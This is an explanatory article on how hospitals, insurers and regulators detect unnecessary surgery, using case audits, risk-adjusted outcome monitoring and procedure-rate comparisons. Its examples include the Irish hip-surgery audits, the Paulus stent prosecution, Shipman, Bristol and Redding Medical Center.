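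Crumlin's patients were different, which weakens the comparison. Thomas judged most of them by the Iowa data on treated hips, so the 98% is poor evidence that he set the threshold for untreated hips correctly. It is better evidence that surgeons elsewhere in the city rarely operated on untreated hips. Temple Street may have received more referrals of children with clicking hips, but that would not explain why it chose surgery for them. Thomas also knew which hospital had sent each file, so removing the surgeons' names did not fully protect against bias.

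Crumlin's letters were sometimes poor, and in some cases Thomas could not have worked out from them how the surgeon had weighed the risks and benefits. The X-rays still supported the surgery. An auditor who read only the letters might have preferred a surgeon who gave a precise but baseless percentage.

The missing records are a bigger limitation. The hospitals supplied records for 241 of an estimated 497 cases at Temple Street and Cappagh, and for 101 of 132 at Crumlin. For two surgeons at Cappagh, missing notes or X-rays excluded some cases. If the cases without supplied records differ from the others, a random sample of the supplied records does not represent them. But even if all of those cases met the criteria, about a third of all the operations at Temple Street and Cappagh would have failed, assuming the sample's combined failure rate of 68% held for all the supplied records.

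The sample may also understate the share of operations that failed the criteria. It includes ten cases from each surgeon, so a surgeon who did 15 operations counts as much as one who did 150, and Thomas found the problem especially among surgeons who did large numbers.

### The review of cases since 2010

In March 2025, Children's Health Ireland began holding cross-hospital meetings to discuss every proposed hip operation. All of its hip surgeons take part, according to its *Update on Developmental Dysplasia of the Hip (DDH) audit recommendations and actions* (2026). So surgeons at Crumlin can question a proposal from Temple Street before the operation.

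Children's Health Ireland also invited past patients to clinics and had seen 1,505 of them by 6 March 2026. Staff there looked for complications and assessed how each child was doing, but not whether the child had needed the operation.

The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, gave that question to an expert panel chaired by Kishore Mulpuri, an orthopaedic surgeon working in Canada. The look-back review covers operations at Temple Street and Cappagh between January 2010 and March 2025, according to HSE's *External Expert Panel Review*. The Irish Times (2025) put the number of children at about 2,200. The experts assess each decision to operate from the X-ray measurements and history that informed it, reading the files and images without examining the child.

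The reviews of individual cases were due to begin by January 2026 and take about a year. On 13 March, The Irish Times' *Promised review of cases of children* (2026) reported that none had begun and that a spokeswoman said the experts were still testing and validating their process. The HSE now says the panel is assessing the decisions, but does not say how many cases it has completed. In October, The Irish Times' *Government rows back on promise to hold tribunal into scoliosis* (2026) reported that the government had retreated from a promised tribunal on children's spinal surgery and related concerns, including unnecessary hip operations.

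If a Temple Street surgeon operated on a child in a private hospital, the review does not cover the case, and Children's Health Ireland advises the parents to contact that hospital.

### How many cases to read

Suppose a share *p* of a surgeon's operations are unnecessary, and an auditor draws *n* of them at random. The chance that one randomly chosen operation was necessary is 1 − p. The chance that all *n* were necessary is (1 − p) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one unnecessary operation is therefore:

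1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of the operations are unnecessary, a sample of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95^10). If 30% are unnecessary, the chance is 97%.

| Share unnecessary | Chance of at least one in 10 cases | Chance of at least one in 30 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 29 |
| 30% | 97% | over 99% | 9 |

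The formula assumes that the surgeon has done far more operations than the auditor reads. If the surgeon has done only 40, of which two were unnecessary, a sample of ten has a 44% chance of including at least one of them, rather than the 40% the formula gives. The sample also has to be random, so the formula doesn't apply if the surgeon picks the files, as Mark Midei could.

A sample of ten cases will therefore usually catch a surgeon who overtreats habitually, but it can easily miss one who does so occasionally. A surgeon who overtreated in 26% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of showing none in a sample of ten. The Crumlin result is reassuring about the surgeons as a group, but much less so about any one of them.

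### When the reviewer is wrong

Finding one unnecessary operation doesn't prove that a surgeon has a pattern of them. Every surgeon misjudges a case now and then, and the reviewer may be wrong.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of justified operations. A surgeon who has never done an unnecessary operation would still have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one adverse finding in ten reviewed cases. If a hospital audited 100 such surgeons and investigated everyone with a single finding, it would investigate about 40 of them needlessly.

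The reviewer will also miss some unnecessary operations. Suppose he catches 80% of them. If 5% of a surgeon's operations are unnecessary, the reviewer will correctly reject 4% of the total (0.05 × 0.8) and wrongly reject 4.75% (0.95 × 0.05), so more than half of his adverse findings would be mistakes.

The hospital could act only when there are several findings, but then it needs more cases. Compare a surgeon with no unnecessary operations and one with 30%, using the same reviewer:

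| Rule | Chance of flagging the surgeon with none | Chance of flagging the surgeon with 30% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 finding in 10 cases | 40% | 96% |
| At least 3 findings in 10 cases | 1% | 55% |
| At least 5 findings in 30 cases | 2% | 94% |

A perfect reviewer would need nine cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one unnecessary operation by the second surgeon. This reviewer needs about 30 to catch that surgeon reliably without also accusing many innocent surgeons.

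These calculations treat a reviewer's mistakes as independent. A reviewer whose threshold for accepting treatment as necessary is wrong will repeat the same mistake, and reading more files will make him more confident without making him more accurate. A hospital can test for this by mixing in unlabelled cases from other surgeons. If he rejects those just as often, his threshold is probably too high.

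A hospital can reasonably start with ten cases per surgeon and read another 20 or 30 if one or two look doubtful. It should not normally end a surgeon's career based on the first ten alone.

### United States v. Paulus

Richard Paulus was a cardiologist at King's Daughters Medical Center in Ashland, Kentucky. He billed Medicare more for angiograms, the X-ray films that show narrowed arteries, than any other doctor in the country. Prosecutors accused him of reporting much more severe narrowing than the films showed and then inserting unnecessary stents. Maryland's licensing board found that Midei had done the same.

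Reviewers had criticised Dr Paulus's work before his trial. Justia's *United States v. Paulus* (2018) describes an audit in which a Medicare contractor selected 19 angiograms and judged the narrowing insufficient for a stent in seven. A private insurer concluded that at least half of his stents were unnecessary. Kentucky's licensing board concluded that he had diagnosed severe narrowing where the films showed none.

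In 2016 a jury convicted Paulus of healthcare fraud and ten counts of making false statements. The trial judge set the verdict aside, partly because he thought the evidence of fraudulent intent was too weak. An appeals court restored it in 2018, holding that the degree of narrowing is a fact that prosecutors can prove or disprove. Before the sentencing, prosecutors gave Paulus a letter he had not seen. Years earlier, when the hospital faced its own legal trouble, its lawyers had written the letter to tell the government that independent consultants had reviewed 1,049 of his cases and judged 75 procedures unnecessary.

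According to *United States v. Richard E. Paulus* (McKeague, 2020), prosecutors had already told the defence that the hospital's consultants had reviewed a random selection and found 75 films with minimal narrowing, but not how large the selection was. The prosecutors had wanted to disclose the letter, but the hospital objected that it was confidential, and the trial judge ordered them not to. Knowing only the number of failures, the defence could not calculate a rate and had no reason to think that the review could help Paulus.

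| Reviewer | Cases reviewed | Cases judged unnecessary or overstated | How the cases were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's consultants | 1,049 | 75 (7%) | At random, from 2009–10 |
| Government's consultants, before the indictment | 496 | 146 (29%) | Not stated in the appeal opinion |
| Ragosta, for the prosecution | 250–300 | 62 (21–25%) | Included the 75 that the hospital had flagged |
| Morrison, for the prosecution | 11 | More than half | At random |
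| Moliterno, for the prosecution | Fewer than 20 | All | Not stated in the appeal opinion |

The gap between 7% and 29% is too large to be due to chance. If the true rate were 7%, a random sample of 496 would contain about 35 unnecessary procedures, and finding 146 would be virtually impossible. The government's consultants must have reviewed a different mix of cases, judged them differently, or both.

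Ragosta's sample has a more obvious problem, which is that it overrepresents suspicious cases. The 75 cases that the hospital had flagged made up at least a quarter of his files, compared with 7% of the hospital's random sample. All 62 of his findings could in principle have come from those 75, yet he called the 62 a "representative sample". A selection like this is a sensible way to examine suspicious cases, but a jury can't use it to estimate how often a doctor overtreats.

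McKeague contrasted the hospital's 7% with a rate of nearly 50% among the government's experts. That overstates the difference, since the largest sample at trial gave about half the higher figure. The contrast still mattered, because prosecutors had told the jury that Paulus falsified his readings "frequently, repetitive[ly], daily", and a rate of 7% fits honest mistakes and differences of opinion much better than 50%. In March 2020 the court vacated the conviction and ordered a new trial. Paulus had already begun a five-year sentence. Associated Press (2020) reported that he was released and that the government agreed to return $1.1 million in restitution.

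The hospital's figure may not be right. The hospital had offered to refund Medicare for each of the 75 procedures, so it had a financial reason to prefer a low count. Prosecutors made a similar point, and McKeague replied that an interested party had also hired the government's main expert. Even 7% is a reason for a hospital to act, because it amounts to 75 procedures that its own consultants judged unnecessary, but that rate alone can't establish that the cardiologist lied.

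Paulus also argued that readings of angiograms vary too much for his to be false. vLex's *United States v. Paulus* lists the studies he relied on. In one, panels of four doctors looked at the same films twice, seven months apart, and six of 14 readings varied between 75% and 100%. Even a difference this large would rarely change the decision, since a cardiologist might reasonably treat either. Another study found differences of 40 percentage points or more, which could turn a justified stent into an unnecessary one. To separate honest variation from a habit of exaggeration, reviewers could have mixed his films with other cardiologists' and checked whether his errors were mostly in one direction.

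The second trial, in 2023, lasted five weeks. The jury acquitted Paulus on one count and could not agree on the other ten, according to The Daily Independent's *Partial mistrial for Kentucky doc accused of unneeded surgeries to defraud insurers* (2023). Prosecutors asked the judge in January 2024 to dismiss the remaining charges, and he did. Cardiovascular Business reports that prosecutors cited "the court's exclusion of meaningful evidence" as a main reason, and Becker's ASC's *Cardiologist's fraud case dismissed* adds that Paulus had already agreed to give up his licence. His lawyers said in PR Newswire's *Federal Judge Dismisses Charges Against Kentucky Cardiologist* (2024) that the case was essentially about legitimate disagreements between experts.

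No conviction against Paulus stands, and the courts never settled how many of his patients needed their stents.

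## Monitoring deaths and complications

Re-reading old X-ray films takes experts a lot of time, and in the Paulus case they still disagreed about what the films showed. Deaths are much easier to count, and nobody disputes whether a patient died. Many hospitals and regulators therefore use outcome monitoring. They track deaths, complications or other results to see whether they exceed what was expected. This can cover every surgeon all the time, but it can miss unnecessary treatment because healthy people usually survive operations they did not need.

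### How many deaths to expect

A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will probably have more deaths than a colleague who takes easier cases. Risk adjustment accounts for this by basing the expected results on the patients' recorded health. Statisticians fit a model to past operations and use it to estimate each new patient's risk of dying, based on facts known before surgery, such as age, diabetes and kidney function. The sum of these risks is the expected number of deaths, which is two for a surgeon with 50 patients at 2% risk and ten at 10% risk.

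Adjusting for patients' risk can make a large difference. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, used records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. Their model put the risk of death at 2.5% for the healthiest patients and 86% for the sickest. Trainee surgeons lost only 2.5% of their patients, compared with 6.6% for the whole centre, so a chart without risk adjustment made them look better than their seniors. But the trainees did the straightforward operations, and risk adjustment allows for their easier patients. It does not allow for the fact that when a trainee's operation went badly, a consultant took over and the case went on the consultant's record.

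### A test after every operation

Annual reports can arrive too late to protect patients. In Massachusetts, the first public notice of one heart surgery programme's high death rate came two to nearly three years after the data were collected. A hospital could instead test a surgeon's results after every operation, but an ordinary significance test, repeated often enough, will by chance flag a surgeon whose performance is normal. The risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio test accounts for this repetition.

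The test compares two explanations of a surgeon's results. Either patients die about as often as the model predicts, or their odds of dying are *R* times as high as predicted. (The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving.) Statisticians choose *R* in advance, often 2.

Suppose a patient's expected risk is *p*. If the surgeon multiplies the odds by *R*, her real risk is Rp ÷ (1 − p + Rp), so with R = 2 a risk of 2% becomes about 3.9%. If she dies, her death was R ÷ (1 − p + Rp) times as probable under the suspicion of high odds as under normal odds. If she survives, the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp). Taking natural logarithms turns both into a single formula, with *y* equal to 1 for a death and 0 for survival:

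score = y log R − log(1 − p + Rp)

Here are five invented patients, with R = 2:

| Patient | Expected risk | Outcome | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Survived | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| B | 10% | Died | +0.60 | 0.58 |
| C | 30% | Survived | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| D | 2% | Died | +0.67 | 0.99 |
| E | 30% | Died | +0.43 | 1.42 |

A death adds more to the total when the patient was low-risk, and a survival subtracts more when the patient was very sick. A total of 1.42 means that these five results are about four times as likely if the surgeon doubles the odds of death as they are if the odds are normal.

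The hospital also decides in advance how often it will accept being wrong. The false-alarm rate, α, is the chance that the test accuses a surgeon whose odds are normal. The miss rate, β, is the chance that it clears a surgeon whose odds really are *R* times too high. These two rates approximately determine the limits:

upper limit = log((1 − β) ÷ α)

lower limit = log(β ÷ (1 − α))

With α at 5% and β at 10%, the upper limit is 2.89 and the lower limit is −2.25. If the total reaches the upper limit, the hospital investigates. If it reaches the lower limit, the test ends in the surgeon's favour, and the hospital has to start a new one to keep monitoring. After the five invented patients, the total is about halfway to the upper limit.

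When deaths are rare, the test needs many patients. If every patient has a 2% risk of dying and the surgeon doubles the odds, the test takes more than 300 operations on average to reach either limit. A surgeon who does 100 a year could work for three years before an alarm.

Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, applied the test with the same error rates and R = 2 to 23,020 bypass operations in Massachusetts. (A bypass uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery.) The state's analysts had identified a high death rate five times, at two hospitals. The test detected all five and gave one alarm that the state's analysis did not support. This is good evidence that the test can reproduce the results of a careful annual analysis sooner, at least for whole hospitals, which do many more operations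 than any one surgeon.

### The CUSUM chart

A surgeon who begins well builds up a negative total in the sequential test. If his work then gets worse, new deaths have to cancel out his earlier good results before the total nears the upper limit. The risk-adjusted cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by using the same scores but resetting the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero. The chart also has no lower limit, so monitoring never ends with a finding in the surgeon's favour.

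The disadvantage is that a CUSUM has no fixed false-alarm rate. If monitoring continues long enough, it will cross its limit even when nothing is wrong. Statisticians therefore choose a limit that gives an acceptable average number of operations between false alarms. At the British heart centre, Steiner and colleagues set the limit at 4.5, which gave an average of about 9,600 operations, or roughly nine years of the centre's work. Gombay, Hussein and Steiner (2011), in *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts*, note that more than half of false alarms come sooner than the average, because a few very long intervals raise the average.

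### Harold Shipman and the Bristol babies

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) examines when the sequential test could have raised an alarm in two British scandals. Both involved excess deaths, which the test detects well, rather than unnecessary treatment.

Harold Shipman was a family doctor near Manchester who murdered his patients, typically older women. Police arrested him in 1998, and a public inquiry later identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones. Spiegelhalter and colleagues applied the test to deaths among his patients aged 65 and over. They found that it could have raised an alarm in 1985, before most of the killings, or only in 1997, after nearly all of them, depending on the data source and whom they compared him with.

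Even the later alarm was possible only in theory. Nobody had figures on death rates for individual family doctors at the time (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*).

The concern at the Bristol Royal Infirmary was that some babies who died after heart surgery might have lived if another hospital had operated. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that, for children under one, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 edition of a national register of heart surgery came out. The register supplied the figures from other hospitals needed for the comparison.

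*An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999), written for the public inquiry, found that 14% of open-heart operations on children at Bristol between 1991 and March 1995 ended in death, compared with 7% at 11 other English centres. Bristol had 62 deaths, which Spiegelhalter estimated was about 34 more than a typical centre would have had. The data allowed only rough adjustment for how ill the children were, but he thought the usual risk factors were unlikely to explain so large a difference. He also warned that figures on early deaths do not measure surviving children's health or quality of life.

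### False alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate that may be tolerable when monitoring one surgeon is too high for monitoring a whole profession. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors when Spiegelhalter and Best wrote. Even if all of them had normal death rates, a 5% rate would put about 1,350 under suspicion. Reducing the rate to 0.1% would cut that number to 27, but it would also raise the upper limit from 2.89 to 6.80, so detecting a dangerous doctor would take much longer. England's hospital regulator faced a larger version of this problem because it was monitoring more than 200,000 indicators of excess deaths at once, according to *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012).

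A pilot study for the Shipman inquiry used CUSUM charts to track deaths between 1993 and 1999 among the patients of 1,009 family doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best write that 12 doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm limit. (The pilot's journal article, *Following Shipman*, gives the number as 33.) The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. An alarm is therefore a reason to review a doctor's cases but does not show that the doctor did anything wrong.

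It also matters when the hospital chooses the test. In September 2000 St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants because of concern about recent deaths. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven tests to all 371 transplants since 1986. One gave its first alarm at the 16th operation, the sequential test at the 56th, and another at the 230th. At the end of the series, three tests indicated a high death rate and four did not. One of the researchers was the hospital's medical director, so they had a stake in the findings, but they rightly warn that if people pick a test after seeing bad results, nobody can calculate how likely it was to give a false alarm.

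### How healthy patients hide deaths

These problems affect any use of outcome monitoring. Unnecessary treatment adds another, because operations on healthy people can make a bad surgeon look average.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 ill patients, each with an expected risk of death of 2%. Two deaths are expected but four patients die, so his death rate is twice the expected rate. He then operates on 100 healthy people and records them as equally ill. All of them survive, so his record now shows four deaths among 200 patients, which matches the expected 2%.

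| Patients | Deaths | Expected deaths | Deaths ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ill | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 100 ill, plus 100 healthy with a correctly recorded risk of 0.2% | 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 ill, plus 100 healthy recorded as ill | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

The false records add two expected deaths but no actual ones, so the surgeon now looks average even though he has become more dangerous. In the sequential test, his total is +0.79 after the 100 ill patients, and the healthy patients reduce it to −1.19. If he operates on another 54 healthy people in the same way and they all survive, the total falls below the lower limit and the test clears him.

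Operating on healthy patients can also hide a surgeon's high death rate among ill patients from a CUSUM chart. If one ill patient in 25 dies, each death raises the chart's running total by more than the 24 survivors lower it, so the total gradually climbs. If the surgeon mixes in healthy patients and only one patient in 50 dies, each death adds 0.67, but the 49 survivors that follow can subtract up to 0.97, so the total falls back to zero before the next death.

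Suppose the surgeon is skilled and loses only two of the 100 ill patients. With the healthy people included, he has two deaths when four were expected, and his hospital may well praise his results.

Recording patients' risks correctly removes most of the masking, as the second row of the table shows. But an alarm would then draw attention to the deaths among ill patients, and the 100 needless operations would still look like successes.

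The surgeon's team usually supplies much of the information used to estimate a patient's risk. Steiner and colleagues report that their centre's risk score deliberately omitted lung disease and the technical difficulty of operating on the arteries. Surgeons judge both subjectively, and a surgeon could overstate them, knowingly or not, until his results always seemed better than predicted. Routine checks of records may not catch this. In Massachusetts, analysts reviewed every case with a bad outcome but only a sample of the others. A healthy patient recorded as ill will almost always have a good outcome, so the case may not be reviewed.

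Hospitals could make some use of suspiciously good results. Steiner and colleagues ran a second chart to detect when the odds of death had halved, mainly so they could update their model. If a surgeon's results crossed that limit, the hospital could also compare the recorded risks of some of the surviving patients with their scans and test results. The surgeon may simply be very good, in which case the scans and test results should match the recorded risks.

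### Redding Medical Center

Redding Medical Center, a hospital in northern California, belonged to the for-profit chain Tenet Healthcare. Chae Hyun Moon directed its cardiology department, and Fidel Realyvasquez Jr. chaired cardiac surgery. Federal officials alleged that both took part in a scheme that led patients to have unnecessary heart procedures, but the allegation never went to trial in criminal court.

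Moon performed cardiac catheterisations, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to take angiograms. ZComm's *Book Review*, which discusses the journalist Stephen Klaidman's book about the hospital, reports that Moon did angiograms that patients did not need and told people with healthy arteries that they had to have surgery at once. It also reports that Realyvasquez performed most of the unnecessary bypasses without looking at the angiograms.

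If that is right, two specialists approved each operation but only one had examined the evidence. The surgeon was the last doctor who could have compared the diagnosis with the film before the operation.

Press reports collected on a University of Wollongong web page describe an FBI agent's affidavit, which said that the two doctors performed an unusually large number of catheterisations. A cardiologist had told the agent that their procedures increased sharply in the early 1990s. Doctors also said they had come across dozens of patients diagnosed by Moon and operated on by Realyvasquez in whom they could find no evidence of heart damage.

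California's published results on bypass surgery could not have shown whether the operations were necessary, because the ratings compared deaths. The state's first report, published in 2001, covered 30,800 operations from 1997 and 1998 at 79 hospitals that had volunteered. It rated most of the hospitals as performing as expected and four as worse, according to California Healthline's *New Report Examines Patient Outcomes for Coronary Bypass Surgery at Hospitals Statewide*. A hospital that operated on people with healthy arteries and recorded them as ill would have improved its rating.

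The state now publishes more measures, but they still don't show whether a patient needed a bypass. *California Hospital Performance Ratings for Coronary Artery Bypass Graft (CABG) Surgery* (2025), from the state's health information department (HCAI), lists deaths, strokes, readmissions within 30 days and how often surgeons used an artery from the chest wall as the graft. A healthy patient will probably do well on all four, even if the bypass was unnecessary.

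The federal investigation started with a patient who refused surgery. In June 2002 Moon reported that John Corapi, a Catholic priest, had splits in his arteries and recommended a bypass. Corapi spent the next two weeks getting other opinions in Las Vegas. His lawyer, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Heart Patient Sues Tenet, Physician*, said Corapi saw five cardiologists, who all told him he did not need the operation. The lawyer said Corapi reported this to the hospital's chief executive, who told him to stick with Moon's plan.

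Corapi and a colleague then went to the FBI, and in October agents seized patients' files from both doctors' offices. The five cardiologists were useful because they were independent of the hospital and assessed whether surgery was needed, which death rates do not show. Most patients sent for urgent surgery by a heart specialist do not spend two weeks consulting other doctors, and those with a real emergency should not.

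Moon suspended his practice because he was losing his malpractice insurance. A year after the raid, the hospital's heart surgery programme had stopped and half the beds were empty. Tenet sold the hospital in July 2004.

The legal cases ended in settlements:

- In August 2003 Tenet agreed to pay $54 million to settle the federal allegations, as California Healthline's *Tenet Healthcare Agrees to $54 Million Settlement Over Alleged Unnecessary Surgeries* reports. It later agreed to add $5.5 million.
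- In November 2005 Moon and Realyvasquez agreed to pay $1.4 million each. They also agreed never again to perform heart procedures or surgery paid for by the federal government, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Redding Docs to Pay Millions to Settle False Claims Act Lawsuit*. Another heart surgeon, Kent Brusett, agreed to pay $250,000 over ten years.
- The same agreement required Realyvasquez, Brusett and a third surgeon to let their insurer pay patients up to the limits of their policies, $24 million in total, as Claims Journal (2005) reports.
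- A county judge later approved the $24 million settlement, which involved 769 former patients, according to California Healthline's *Judge Approves Settlement Related to Allegedly Unnecessary Cardiac Procedures*.

A critical account on another University of Wollongong page notes that the defendants admitted no guilt and that prosecutors did not charge the doctors. The settlements therefore do not establish how many of the 769 patients had healthy arteries. *Dozens of patients allege unnecessary heart surgery* (Charatan, 2003) describes an earlier lawsuit on behalf of 82 patients, nine of whom had died. The suit attributed some of those deaths to unnecessary surgery. Any deaths among patients with healthy arteries would have counted toward the hospital's death rate, but as failed treatments for heart disease.

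### Outcomes that reveal more

Some results help show whether a patient needed an operation. Tissue committees used to check whether the tissue surgeons removed was normal, and a hospital could track each surgeon's rate of normal specimens as it tracks deaths. A bypass doesn't remove a diseased organ that can be examined, so the closest equivalent is to have a second person read the angiogram without knowing what the first reader reported.

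Patients' own accounts are useful for assessing operations meant to relieve pain or disability. Since 2009 the NHS in England has asked people having a hip or knee replacement to answer questions about pain and daily activities before surgery and again about six months later. In the United States, Medicare requires hospitals to collect similar questionnaires for inpatient hip and knee replacements performed since July 2024. Researchers call the answers patient-reported outcomes. They are harder for a surgeon to falsify than his own notes, provided that his staff do not fill in the forms.

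The score before the operation may be more informative than the score after it. The Oxford Hip Score, one of the questionnaires used in England, runs from 0 to 48, and higher is better. Suppose one surgeon's patients average 18 before surgery and 40 afterwards, while another's average 42 before and 45 afterwards. The second surgeon's patients have better final scores and perhaps fewer complications, but they gained only three points on average, and many had little room to improve. A hospital that saw those figures should review the second surgeon's patients' X-rays.

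An improvement in symptoms does not prove that the treatment was necessary, because people often seek treatment when they feel worst and some would have recovered anyway. In the Finnish shoulder trial, patients who had a placebo operation reported almost the same pain ten years later as those who had the real one. A hospital that compared only the scores before and after surgery would have credited the operation with any recovery that would have happened without it.

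Missing answers are another problem, because patients who did badly may be less likely to return the second form. A hospital that gets replies from half its patients can't assume that the rest feel the same.

Symptom scores are least useful when a treatment is meant to prevent a later problem. A woman with early breast cancer may feel well before surgery, and so may a woman whose surgeon falsely tells her she has cancer. A child with a shallow hip socket may also feel well before surgery.

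Repeat operations can also be a warning, as with the woman who was allegedly having her seventh operation by Perwaiz in six years. A surgeon may be repeating work that he did badly, treating a disease that keeps coming back, or operating each time without a good reason. To tell which, somebody has to compare the reason for each operation with the scans and pathology. The hospital also has to find records of the earlier operations, which may have taken place somewhere else.

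## Comparing procedure rates, recorded reasons and bills

An unnecessary operation on a healthy person may cause no complications, but it nearly always produces a bill. Insurers therefore compare how often clinicians perform a procedure, and some disease registries also compare the reasons clinicians record for it. These comparisons can cover every doctor in a country at little cost, before any patient complains. But they only show who differs from colleagues, and most of the information comes from the clinicians being compared or their staff.

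### Procedures per patient

An analyst first chooses a denominator, the group of people against which to count procedures. The analyst then adjusts for differences between patients, sets limits on how far a rate may be from the average, and investigates outliers, the clinicians whose rates differ from their peers' by more than chance would readily explain.

Suppose one cardiologist sees 1,500 patients a year and puts stents in 150 of them, while another sees 300 and puts stents in 90. The first does more procedures only because she sees more patients. She puts stents in 10% of her patients and he puts them in 30% of his, so his rate is the one worth looking into. Mark Midei's 30 stents in a day were remarkable, but that number doesn't show how many patients he sent home without one.

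Referrals can make either figure misleading. If other cardiologists send the second doctor only patients with severe narrowing, he will do many procedures however careful he is, and 30% may even be low. If the first doctor sees anyone who is worried about their heart, 10% may be too high. A doctor can also lower his rate by seeing more healthy people. If the second cardiologist gives free heart checks to 600 of them, his rate falls from 30% to 10%, although he has placed the same 90 stents.

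Counting procedures per patient treated leaves out everyone who had none, so a doctor who gives each healthy patient one needless stent gets the lowest possible rate. Counting procedures per 1,000 residents avoids the referral problem, but it can't identify the doctor responsible because the rate covers a whole area.

Risk adjustment works as it does for deaths, except that the analyst estimates how many procedures typical doctors would have done on similar patients.

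### How far from average is too far

A funnel plot is a graph that shows each clinician's rate against the number of patients. If the average rate is *p* and a clinician has *n* patients, the usual outer limits are:

p ± 3√(p(1−p)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a rate varies by chance. It shrinks as *n* grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. Here are the upper limits for an average rate of 20%, with the chance of flagging a clinician whose true rate is 30%:

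| Patients | Upper limit | Chance of flagging a clinician with a true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 14% |
| 200 | 28% | about 70% |
| 800 | 24% | over 99% |

A clinician with 50 patients can do the procedure 50% more often than average and usually not be flagged. Narrower limits would catch more of these clinicians but also flag more average ones, so it is better to combine several years of each clinician's figures if the insurer can wait.

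With limits this wide, chance alone should put only about 1 in 740 average clinicians above the upper limit. In practice many more exceed it, because patients and referrals differ in ways that the adjustment misses. So most outliers probably do differ from their peers, but the reason need not be unnecessary treatment.

### Why an outlier needs a case review

Suppose 50 of 10,000 clinicians routinely give unnecessary treatment. A test with 80% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate would flag 40 of them, along with 199 of the other 9,950. If an insurer accused all 239 clinicians, about five in six of the accusations would be wrong.

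The list is still useful because it raises the share of offenders from 0.5% to 17%. Reviewers could then read 30 cases for each clinician on it and act when a clinician has at least five adverse findings. If the offenders overtreat in 30% of cases, the imperfect reviewer from the earlier audit example would identify about 38 offenders and wrongly flag four other clinicians. This would require reading 7,170 files, compared with 300,000 to review everyone.

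This assumes that the reviewers look at the source evidence, since a false diagnosis could otherwise mislead them as well as the statistics.

### Did stent practice improve, or only the records?

The American College of Cardiology's CathPCI registry records why stent and balloon procedures are done as well as how many. Hospital staff fill in a standard form with the patient's symptoms, drugs and test results. An algorithm matches the patient to one of 198 scenarios, which a panel of 17 experts had rated using a version of the RAND method. In 2011 the registry began showing hospitals how the ratings of their procedures compared with those at other hospitals.

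At 766 hospitals that took part throughout, the share of non-acute procedures rated inappropriate fell from 26.2% to 13.3% between July 2009 and December 2014. Non-acute procedures are those for patients without a heart attack or unstable angina, which is chest pain that comes on at rest or is quickly getting worse. The number of these procedures fell by a third, from 89,704 in 2010 to 59,375 in 2014. Hospitals still varied considerably in 2014, when a quarter of them had more than 22.9% of their non-acute procedures rated inappropriate.

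Some of this improvement may have existed only in the records. The number of non-acute patients recorded as having chest pain that markedly limited ordinary activity rose from 13,442 to 20,727, while the amount of artery disease on their films changed little. Turning away patients with mild symptoms would raise the proportion with severe pain, but not the number. Doctors may have asked about symptoms more carefully or exaggerated them.

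A doctor could also avoid the stricter criteria by recording stable chest pain as unstable angina, because the panel considered nearly all stents for acute patients appropriate. Wadhera, Sukul and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Trends in Unstable Angina Diagnosis Codes for Outpatient Percutaneous Coronary Interventions*, looked for this in 615,649 procedures in three states. They studied outpatients because hospitals normally admit patients with genuine unstable angina.

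| Outpatient procedures coded for unstable angina | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 242 | 3,179 |
| Michigan | 587 | 1,426 |
| Florida | 1,231 | 1,686 |

The share of procedures coded as acute inpatient cases did not fall by a matching amount, which suggests that hospitals were not simply moving genuine acute cases to outpatient care. New York accounts for about 70% of the three-state increase. Its Medicaid programme had announced in 2011 that it would stop paying for inappropriate procedures, so doctors and hospitals there had an extra reason to change the code.

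*Gaming, Upcoding, Fraud, and the Stubborn Persistence of Unstable Angina*, a commentary published with the study, argues more broadly that diagnoses are being miscoded. More sensitive blood tests now detect small heart attacks in many patients who would once have been diagnosed with unstable angina, so that diagnosis should have become rare. Yet doctors gave it as the reason for 40% of American procedures in 2014.

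*Trends in Coded Indications for Percutaneous Coronary Interventions* (Dayoub, Nathan and colleagues, 2021) presents contrary evidence. It compares Medicare patients, whose hospitals began receiving appropriateness reports in 2011, with patients at Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, which did not receive them. The share of procedures coded as acute rose in both groups, by about 2.0 percentage points a year in Medicare and 1.2 in the VA. After allowing for earlier trends, the researchers found no significant difference that they could attribute to the reports. Codes for unstable angina became less common in both groups. Two of the researchers, Wadhera and Robert Yeh, had also worked on the three-state study.

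The second study is better evidence about the reports' effect because it has a comparison group. But it doesn't test whether any diagnosis was correct, and a large change in New York might not show up in a national sample.

The total number of procedures is harder to alter through coding. Cardiovascular Business' *PCI rates down 10%, new analysis shows* reports that the overall PCI rate in four states fell by almost 10% between 2010 and 2017, mainly because elective procedures became less common. Doctors therefore probably stopped doing some doubtful procedures, and some probably changed the diagnoses they recorded too. Nobody can tell from codes alone how much of each occurred.

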